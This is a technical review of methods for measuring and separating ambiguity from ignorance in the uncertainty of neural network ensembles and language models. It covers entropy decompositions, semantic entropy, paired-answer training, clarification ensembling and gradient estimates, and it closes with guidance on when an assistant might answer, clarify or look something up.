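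$$\text{total}=h(s/2),\qquad \text{average entropy}=\tfrac12\,h(s)$$

and mutual information is the difference.

| $s$ | Total uncertainty | Average entropy | Mutual information | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.003 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 0.199 | 0.163 | 0.036 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.562 | 0.347 | 0.216 | 38% |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 100% |

Christensen and colleagues prove that, with two classes, an ensemble with a given total uncertainty has the most disagreement when every member but one is certain. These rows are therefore upper limits on disagreement. Two members with a total of 0.199 nats can't have more than 0.036 nats of mutual information, however much or little they have learned.

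More members relax the limit. Suppose the average probability of "dog" is 0.95, so the total is 0.199 nats:

| Members | Most divided ensemble | Mutual information | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One at 1, one at 0.9 | 0.036 | 18% |
| 5 | Four at 1, one at 0.75 | 0.086 | 43% |
| 10 | Nine at 1, one at 0.5 | 0.129 | 65% |
| 20 | Nineteen at 1, one at 0 | 0.199 | 100% |

Only the last ensemble can represent a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong about a noise-free label. Smaller ensembles have to represent some of that uncertainty as noise in the label.

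In each of these ensembles the average entropy is $h(s)/M$, because only one member is unsure. This average can't exceed $\ln 2/M$, which is 0.347 nats for two members and 0.069 for ten. All the unattainable splits lie below that level. Christensen and colleagues have a proof for two classes and a conjecture for more classes that agrees with their simulations.

The limit affects large networks most because they tend to be the most confident. For small $s$, the largest possible share of disagreement is roughly

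$$\frac{\ln M}{1+\ln(M/s)}$$

which goes to zero as $s$ does. With ten members and $s=0.001$, it is 23%.

Christensen and colleagues trained EfficientNets, a family of image classifiers, on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, leaving out three classes of each to serve as unfamiliar inputs. The networks had between 4 and 41 million weights, and their members came from ensembles or from dropout. As the networks grew, average entropy and mutual information both fell, and disagreement's share of the total dropped to about 20% in the largest. Accuracy and detection of the unfamiliar classes improved, though average entropy often detected them better than mutual information did. The arithmetic limit probably contributes to the falling share, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of networks genuinely agreeing more.

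Adding networks raised the share, as expected from the limit, but a rise is also expected because small ensembles underestimate, on average, the disagreement that a very large one would show. Suppose half of all the networks one might train are certain that an animal is a dog, and half are certain that it is a cat. The mutual information over all of them is 0.693 nats. Two networks picked at random agree half the time, so their mutual information averages only 0.347 nats. With five networks, the average is 0.577 nats.

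A standard correction, the jackknife, recalculates mutual information with each member left out in turn:

$$I_{\text{corrected}}=M\,I-(M-1)\times(\text{average of }I\text{ with one member left out})$$

The correction needs no further runs of the networks. With two networks, leaving one out gives an estimate of zero, so the correction doubles the original estimate, and the average becomes the correct 0.693. But a single corrected estimate is either 0 or 1.386, twice the maximum possible for two classes. The correction is therefore better suited to averages over many inputs than to a decision about one. In experiments by Christensen and colleagues, the corrected average mutual information stayed mostly level as networks were added, except where there were fewer networks than classes.

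### Errors that every member shares

Even an ensemble with infinitely many members would not reveal a mistake that all of them make. A likely source of such mistakes is shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a feature that happens to correlate with the label in the training data. If every dog in the training set stands on grass, all the members may assign a probability near 1 to "dog" when shown a cat on grass. Mutual information and total uncertainty are then both close to zero.

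*Trust Me, I Know the Way* (Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann, 2025) tested how shortcuts affect disagreement in ensembles of three networks. The networks learned to sort the digits 1 to 9 into three classes, with colour added to training images as a shortcut that revealed the class. They were then tested on zeros, which belonged to none of the classes. When most or all of the training images were coloured, the networks were nearly certain of their answers but contradicted one another, so mutual information was close to its maximum. Without the shortcut, they disagreed on only some of the zeros. Apparently, networks that rely on a shortcut make different guesses when a test image lacks it.

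In one case, where the shortcut was a single coloured pixel in every training image, the members first disagreed about the zeros but came to agree later in training. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann also note that members could all settle on the same shortcut without any conflict. The grass example is of this kind, but their experiments did not test it because the test images didn't contain a misleading colour.

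Shared error doesn't always disappear from the uncertainty estimates. It can turn up as noise. Suppose that every member predicts a temperature of 23 degrees when the true mean is 20 and the true noise variance is 1. If each network also learns a variance from its own errors on the training data, the best value for it to learn is

$$\sigma^2+(\mu-\hat\mu)^2=1+3^2=10$$

Trained networks can agree with one another while all making an error that a better model would remove, and that error is then counted as noise. *Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) shows this with an ensemble trained on a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, with almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, with a lot of noise. On the left, the networks missed the oscillations, estimated high noise and hardly disagreed.

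Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, checked whether this is typical. They took real inputs from 13 datasets and generated the outcomes from known random processes, so that they could calculate which functions remained plausible given the data. They define epistemic uncertainty as the sum of how much the plausible functions differ and how far the deployed prediction lies from their average, which is its bias. Most of the 17 methods they tested tracked the differences between functions more closely than the sum, and so missed the bias.

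Disagreement can grow much less than error when conditions change. In *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026), three networks used the same fixed features to predict how a physical scene would develop. Under actions unlike those in training, the error after ten steps was 2.6 times as large, but disagreement was only 1.2 times as large. *Wrong Together* (2026) measured shared error among language models that simulate users' answers. The simulators shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and 65% of that shared part was the same in every country. Errors that are the same in every country cancel out in comparisons between countries, which may be why disagreement predicted errors better for those comparisons than for absolute levels.

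A fall in disagreement between trained networks is less worrying if their ignorance falls faster. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, divide a model's avoidable loss into a part due to disagreement, which disappears when the ensemble members' predictions are combined, and a part that remains because the members share it. In one family of models, their fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size reduces the disagreement part by about 31% and the shared part by about 42%. The shared part fell faster in all six families they fitted, so disagreement accounted for a growing share of the avoidable loss. The size of that share depends on an estimate of the lowest possible loss on text, which nobody knows exactly.

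### Making members more independent

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* offers the most favourable evidence for ordinary ensembles. Their members see the same data and differ only in the randomness of training, so they might miss the uncertainty that comes from having one dataset and not another. The paper measured this by retraining ensembles on randomly reweighted versions of the data. The disagreement due to the data was only 11% as large as that due to training randomness on CIFAR-10 and 30% on ImageNet, but 66% on a set of 900 skin images. An ordinary ensemble also ranked inputs almost exactly as the training-randomness part did, with correlations of 0.94 or more. Retraining on altered data may therefore add little when data are plentiful. However, every network in each comparison had the same architecture, and the theory assumes that the model can represent the truth, so the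 study cannot detect errors that all the networks share.

Ensembles whose members share training to save compute lose much of this variety. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained members together partway, then continued training each one separately on the same data in a different order. Members that separated halfway through training disagreed about 63% less than independent members. Small add-on modules trained on top of one shared network, a common way to adapt language models, showed only a quarter to a half of the disagreement of full networks that separated at the same point. This fits the weak disagreement that de Jong and colleagues saw after fine-tuning from shared weights.

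Training an ensemble's networks separately can reduce overconfidence but may not be enough to remove it. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined a model that predicts a robot's movements with an ensemble whose members share most of their layers. Replacing this ensemble with separately trained networks halved the overconfidence. Even so, 100 steps ahead, intervals that should have contained the true outcome 68% of the time did so only 15% of the time.

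Training can also reward ensemble members for disagreeing. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that such a reward increased disagreement at every model size but made each member's predictions worse, which largely cancelled the benefit of combining them. Disagreement produced by making the members worse is a poor measure of what the data leave uncertain.

Prior functions, the fixed random networks from the Neural Testbed, keep the ensemble members' predictions different mainly where data are missing. Young credits Osband and colleagues with showing that members trained in a similar way can be true draws from a posterior, if their starting weights come from the prior and training stays anchored to those weights. The size of the random functions determines how much the members disagree far from the data, so a developer still has to choose it, preferably by checking joint predictions on labelled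 inputs unlike the training set.

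## Telling ambiguity from ignorance in language models

Few developers can afford to train a large language model five times to get an ensemble. They usually have one model and measure its uncertainty by asking it the same question repeatedly. The answers can differ because the model samples its words at random, but they are all draws from the same vector of probabilities, whereas each member of an ensemble produces its own vector. Sampling more answers therefore gives a better estimate of that one vector's entropy, which is the total uncertainty, but no information about disagreement between members.

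If each answer were treated as an ensemble member that gives that answer probability 1, the average entropy would be zero and the mutual information would equal the total uncertainty. All uncertainty, including any caused by ambiguity, would then be counted as ignorance.

### Two questions about the Beatles

Suppose we ask a language model two questions: to name any member of the Beatles, and to say which of the four was born first. The model has not learned the answer to the second. Over many draws, it gives each name a quarter of the time for both questions, so the entropy of its answers is $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$ nats in both cases. Every answer to the first question is right, but three in four answers to the second are wrong, because Ringo Starr was the oldest.

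Comparing two answers from the true source to the same question can distinguish ambiguity from ignorance. Suppose people asked to name a Beatle choose each of the four equally often. Two people then give the same name with probability $4\times(1/4)^2=1/4$, whereas two people who know which Beatle was born first always give the same name. After seeing one true answer, a model should therefore keep the probability of that answer at 0.25 for the open question and raise it to 1 for the factual one. This requires predicting the two answers jointly, which training on one answer per question does not teach.

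### Grouping answers by meaning

A language model can word the same answer in many ways. If ten draws give "Ringo" four times, "Ringo Starr" three times and "It was Ringo" three times, the entropy over wordings is 1.089 nats, although the model has named the same person every time. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, removes this variation. A second model compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. The method then adds up the probabilities within each group and calculates the entropy over the groups, which is zero in this example.

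In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used such scores to detect confabulations, meaning arbitrary and incorrect answers. But even after grouping, the score is still the entropy of a single prediction. In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore class semantic entropy as an estimate of total uncertainty. Semantic entropy is 1.386 nats for both Beatles questions, and zero for a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

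The score also depends on the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities before sampling. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and three others 0.1 each, so the entropy is 0.940 nats. Halving the temperature squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which lowers the entropy to 0.284 nats without changing what the model has learned. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* treats the randomness from sampling as a third source of uncertainty, alongside ambiguous prompts and gaps in knowledge.

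### Why entropy works on trivia

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) explain why entropy does well in the usual tests but not on open questions. Let $p$ be the model's distribution over groups of answers and $p^*$ the true one. The model's expected log loss is the entropy of $p^*$, which is the question's real ambiguity, plus the divergence between $p^*$ and $p$, which they take as the model's epistemic uncertainty.

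If there is only one right answer, the ambiguity is zero and the divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer. High entropy then guarantees a large divergence, because the model can't give any answer a high probability, including the right one. For example, with two possible answers and an entropy of at least 0.611 nats, the right answer has a probability of at most 0.7, so the divergence is at least 0.357 nats.

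Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, since the model may be confidently wrong. But a model with a low average loss cannot be confidently wrong often. Suppose the average loss is 0.3 nats, and 80% of predictions have an entropy of 0.325 nats or less. Each of these predictions gives one answer a probability of at least 0.9, so if that answer is wrong, the loss is at least $-\ln 0.1=2.303$. Confident mistakes can therefore make up at most 0.3/2.303, or 13%, of all predictions, which is 16% of the confident ones.

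Neither guarantee holds when a question can have several right answers. Whatever the model predicts, the truth may match it exactly, and the divergence is then zero. But the only right answer may also be the one to which the model gives the lowest probability, and the divergence is then at least $\ln K$ for $K$ possible answers. No function of $p$ can distinguish these cases. The two Beatles questions are an example, with divergences of 0 and 1.386.

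High entropy can be a good sign. If people asked to name a Beatle choose each of the four equally often, a model that gives John Lennon a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each has an entropy of only 0.168 nats, but its divergence from people's answers is 2.075 nats.

Tomov and colleagues extend their objection to ensembles. If four members are each certain of a different Beatle, their mutual information is at its maximum, yet their average matches the truth for the open question. The objection is correct but less serious here. If the truth is equally likely to be any one of the members' predictions, the expected divergence of the average from the truth is exactly the mutual information. Mutual information can therefore be misleading for a particular question and still be right on average if this condition holds, which has to be tested empirically.

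### A test with known answer frequencies

To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with several right answers and a known probability for each. They built two sets in the following steps:

- They took questions from two existing collections, AmbigQA and MAQA, and had a language model rephrase each to ask for exactly one answer. "What are the essential components of the fire triangle?" became a request for one component.
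- They extracted a keyword from each question and searched 65 million short passages of English Wikipedia for those containing both the keyword and a candidate answer.
- They had another language model check that each passage really stated the fact.
- They used each answer's share of the remaining passages as its true probability, and discarded questions where any answer had no passages.

For a question about the fire triangle, heat had 31 passages, fuel 32 and oxygen 25, which gives an entropy of 1.1 nats. For a question about a princess in the film *Frozen*, Elsa had 188 passages and Anna 91, which gives an entropy of 0.63 nats. The final sets had 2,553 questions from AmbigQA and 468 from MAQA. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar probabilities.

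They then tested three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, each before and after training to follow instructions. The score is the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher estimated uncertainty also has the larger divergence from the truth. Guessing would score 0.5. TriviaQA, the comparison set, has one right answer per question. The ranges below cover all six versions of the models, except that the ensemble combines the three models:

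| Estimator | TriviaQA | AmbigQA questions | MAQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.52–0.59 |
| Probability of the likeliest wording | 0.69–0.79 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.49–0.56 |
| Variation weighted by relevance | 0.73–0.86 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.51–0.62 |
| Asking again with an earlier answer | 0.69–0.90 | 0.56–0.66 | 0.53–0.60 |
| Linear probe of internal features | 0.65–0.75 | 0.56–0.59 | 0.57–0.65 |
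| Small network on internal features | 0.69–0.80 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Mutual information of three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.50–0.51 |

Tomov and colleagues describe the results on ambiguous questions as close to random. That is fair for MAQA but a little strong for AmbigQA, where many questions have one dominant answer. *MAQA* (2024) had already found that questions with several answers hurt uncertainty estimates more in its own dataset than in AmbigQA. It attributes this difference to AmbigQA's questions, most of which inherently call for one answer.

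Mutual information was the best estimator on TriviaQA for most of the models and the worst on MAQA for nearly all of them. It may do badly on MAQA because training to follow instructions often makes a model give the same answer every time. If one model always names Elsa and another always names Anna, their mutual information is 0.693 nats, even though both answers are correct. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the ensemble of models without that training did no better.

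The problem was worse in larger models. Within one family, going from 1 to 27 billion parameters raised semantic entropy's score on TriviaQA from 0.78 to 0.93 but lowered it on MAQA from 0.69 to 0.52. Tomov and colleagues suggest that a small model often knows none of the right answers and produces a wide spread of arbitrary ones, so its high entropy indicates ignorance, while a larger model's high entropy more often reflects ambiguity in the question.

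The test's main weakness is its definition of ignorance. A model that always answers "Elsa" is always right, but it diverges from the Wikipedia frequencies by about 0.87 nats, because the test assigns a probability of 0.01 to an answer the model never produces. A model that keeps Elsa and Anna in the right proportion, but names a princess from some other film a third of the time, diverges by only $\ln 1.5=0.405$. The second model therefore counts as less ignorant, although a user would be better off with the first. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would approach these frequencies with unlimited data. When they allowed for error in the counts, the estimators did slightly worse.

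The experiment shows that the estimators fail to predict distance from Wikipedia's frequencies, which is not quite the same as failing to predict false answers. The argument that $p$ alone cannot separate ambiguity from ignorance doesn't depend on the experiment. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) evaluates models against exact ground-truth uncertainty, which is a more reliable standard than counts from text.

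### Asking again with an earlier answer in the prompt

Telling ambiguity from ignorance requires information beyond $p$. In 2024, Yadkori and colleagues proposed a method that gets this information from the model itself. As Tomov and colleagues describe it, the method draws an answer, adds it to the prompt as a possible answer, and asks the question again. The idea is that a model that knows the answer will rarely change it because of a wrong suggestion.

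In the ideal case, suggesting "Paul" would leave the probability of each name at 0.25 for the open Beatles question, and the mutual information between successive answers would be zero. For the question about who was born first, the model would switch to "Paul", and the mutual information would be 1.386 nats.

But the model made up the suggestion, so it isn't evidence. The method works only if the model treats the suggestion as evidence when it lacks the relevant knowledge and ignores it otherwise. A model may just as easily repeat "Paul" in answer to the open question because the name is in the prompt, or avoid it because someone has already said it. Tomov and colleagues call the method's assumptions unrealistic, citing research on how models behave when a prompt contradicts what they have learned. In their test, the method scored about the same as semantic entropy.

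### Training on pairs of answers

A model can learn how much seeing one answer should change its prediction of another if its training data contain pairs of real answers to the same question. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) collect two independent answers to each question. They train the model to predict the first from the question alone, and the second from the question and the first answer. They compare this to letting a student look at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know the answer.

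After training, the method needs no second person. The model scores its own answer $y$ twice, once normally and once as if someone had just given $y$ as the first answer. Write $p(y)$ for the first probability and $p(y\mid y)$ for the second. Johnson and colleagues use two quantities:

$$V=p(y)\big(p(y\mid y)-p(y)\big),\qquad C=\frac{p(y)}{p(y\mid y)}$$

They prove that if the model's predictions for pairs are calibrated, $V$ is the variance of the true probability of $y$ among questions the model cannot tell apart. They also prove that the share of answers the true source would never give is at most 1 minus the average of $C$.

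| Question | $p(y)$ | $p(y\mid y)$ | $V$ | $C$ | Highest possible share of false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name one of the Beatles | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Which Beatle was born first? | 0.25 | 1 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 75% |

The bound is exact in both cases.

Johnson and colleagues tested this on a small language model trained from scratch to make true statements about the digits of π. Many statements are true of any one digit (that it is even, for example, or how to spell it), so even a correct statement has a low probability. The model had not learned digit 2,506, and it gave the statement that this digit is even a probability of 2.5%. The ratio $C$ for that statement was 0.53, close to the chance that a random digit is even. The statement that the digit is spelled S-E-V-E-N had a $C$ of 0.094, close to the one-in-ten chance of guessing a digit. The ratio thus removed the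 variation in wording without grouping answers.

Across the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was generally slightly below the bound. Filtering by $C$ left about as many false statements as, or fewer than, filtering by probability or by the size of groups of answers with the same meaning. $C$ should never exceed 1, but it occasionally reached 10,000 or more, mostly when the first answer was malformed.

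The method can also detect errors that every member of an ensemble shares. Johnson and colleagues used photographs with labels from more than 50 people each, and made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling the middle of each image. The average squared error of an eight-network ensemble rose from 0.053 to 0.148, but its estimate of that error stayed at 0.014. For their best pair-trained network, the error rose from 0.052 to 0.150 and the estimate from 0.054 to 0.153.

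This method has the best theoretical support of those covered here, but it needs pairs of answers to the same question, which most datasets lack. The two answers must also be independent. If two websites copied the same mistake, a model trained on them would learn to expect agreement that came only from copying. Even with perfect data, the method measures how far the model's predictions are from those of the people who supplied the answers, so a misconception common among them would count as knowledge. Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting pairs for fine-tuning, the last stage of training, but their language experiment used a model with only 19 million parameters.

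### Clarifying the question

Some questions have several answers because they are incomplete. "Who is the president of this country?" has one right answer as soon as the country is clear. Hou and colleagues developed a method for such questions:

1. A language model writes several clarified versions of the question, such as one for each country.
2. The model under test answers each version several times.
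3. The usual identity splits the entropy of the averaged answers into mutual information and average entropy.

Hou and colleagues replace the ensemble members with clarified versions of the question, which swaps the usual roles of mutual information and average entropy. Here, mutual information measures ambiguity, and average entropy measures the uncertainty that remains after clarification, which they attribute to ignorance.

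If four countries are equally likely and the model knows all four presidents, the mutual information is 1.386 nats and the average entropy is zero. The question about which Beatle was born first needs no clarification, so the mutual information is zero and the average entropy is 1.386 nats. Both values are the same for the request to name any Beatle, which is also clear but has four right answers, so the method would count this ambiguity as ignorance. Hou and colleagues assume that unclear input is the only source of ambiguity, while Tomov and colleagues study the kind that no clarification can remove.

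Hou and colleagues tested how well different uncertainty scores identified the ambiguous questions among 200 from AmbigQA, where guessing would give 50%. Their method scored 72% when GPT-4 wrote the clarifications, compared with 55% for semantic entropy. It reached 90% with the dataset's own clarifications, so much of the difficulty lies in identifying what is unclear. They also imitated an ensemble by changing the worked examples in the prompt. Its average entropy was 0.13 nats for both clear and ambiguous questions, so it didn't help distinguish them.

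Asking a model whether a question is ambiguous has not worked well. Shi, Castellucci and colleagues report in *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models* that earlier prompt-based methods were largely no better than guessing.

*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) treats ambiguity as dependent on the model, and the clarification method shows why. London has hosted the summer Olympics three times, so a question about "the London Olympics" is ambiguous. A model that has learned only about 2012 would have nothing to clarify and would give one confident answer. The method's estimate of ambiguity therefore depends on what the model knows, and ignorance can distort it.

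### Estimates from the weights

Another approach looks inside a single model for signs of how firmly the training data determined its answer. Grünefeld and colleagues calculate the gradient $g$ of an answer's probability, which shows how much that probability would change if each weight changed slightly. If the weights are uncertain by the same small amount $\sigma$ in every direction, independently of one another, the variance of the probability is approximately

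$$\sigma^2\lVert g\rVert^2$$

The epistemic estimate is the squared length of the gradient. For an answer of several words, the method uses the average probability of the answer's tokens, the pieces of text that the model produces one at a time. The calculation takes one backward pass through the network, and in the paper's tests it was 46 to 107 times faster than methods that generate extra answers.

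Their aleatoric estimate is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the answer. They assume that the trained model's probability equals the average over all plausible weights, which makes $p(1-p)$ the total variance. It is 0.1875 for both Beatles questions. They cite the results of Tomov and colleagues among their reasons for using variance instead of entropy, but the impossibility argument covers every function of the prediction, including variance, so only the gradient adds information beyond the prediction.

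They tested how well the estimates identified wrong answers, averaged over four models. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and 0.5 is again the score for guessing:

| Estimate | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| $p(1-p)$ | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Both combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is right | 0.69 | 0.55 |

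The gradient alone was hardly better than guessing, but combining it with $p(1-p)$ raised the score on TruthfulQA from 0.60 to 0.63. Neither set of questions comes with known answer frequencies, so the test does not show whether the gradient separates ambiguity from ignorance. Semantic entropy scored far lower on TriviaQA than in the test by Tomov and colleagues. They used different models and measured the probability of the right answer instead of whether one particular answer was right, so scores from different papers are not comparable.

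Since $\sigma$ is unknown, neither the ratio of the two estimates nor a comparison between models is meaningful. A classifier trained on three models' estimates to detect wrong answers did no better than guessing on the fourth model. Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that the results vary too much to be used reliably on individual answers.

### What an assistant should do

An assistant that abstains whenever entropy is high would refuse to name a Beatle. Chow's rule, which abstains when the top probability is too low, makes the same mistake. It takes 1 minus the top probability as the error rate, which is correct only if one answer is right. The appropriate response depends on why the answers vary:

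| | Name one of the Beatles | Which Beatle was born first? | Who is the president? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the model's answers | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Disagreement between clarified versions | 0 | 0 | 1.386 |
| What one true answer reveals about the next | 0 | 1.386 | 0 |
| Useful response | Give any name, or list all four | Look it up, or abstain | Ask which country |

These are ideal values. The last column assumes that the true answers come from people who each guess the country independently.

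When a question is unclear, Hou and colleagues suggest showing the user a few clarified versions to choose from. In their tests, the model's answers were more likely to include the one the user wanted when it worked from more clarifications. If no user is available, the assistant can answer each version and say which version each answer addresses.

Looking up the answer is often the best way to tell whether a question has one answer or several. Comparing two independent sources serves the same purpose as comparing two true answers. If the sources agree, the question probably has one answer, which the assistant can now give. If they give different but compatible answers, the question is open and a list is appropriate.

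Many real questions involve both ambiguity and ignorance. Tomov and colleagues give the example of someone asking which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, which has several plausible answers. A model might produce three suitable drugs and one unsuitable one, each a quarter of the time. The entropy is again 1.386 nats, and neither listing every drug nor abstaining is right. The assistant can instead check each drug separately, because whether a given drug treats type 2 diabetes has one right answer, and entropy is informative for such questions. Asking the model to check its own answers may help with plain facts, given its score of 0.69 on TriviaQA, but it seems to do little against common misconceptions, given its score of 0.55 on TruthfulQA. For a medical question, the assistant should check each drug against an outside source.
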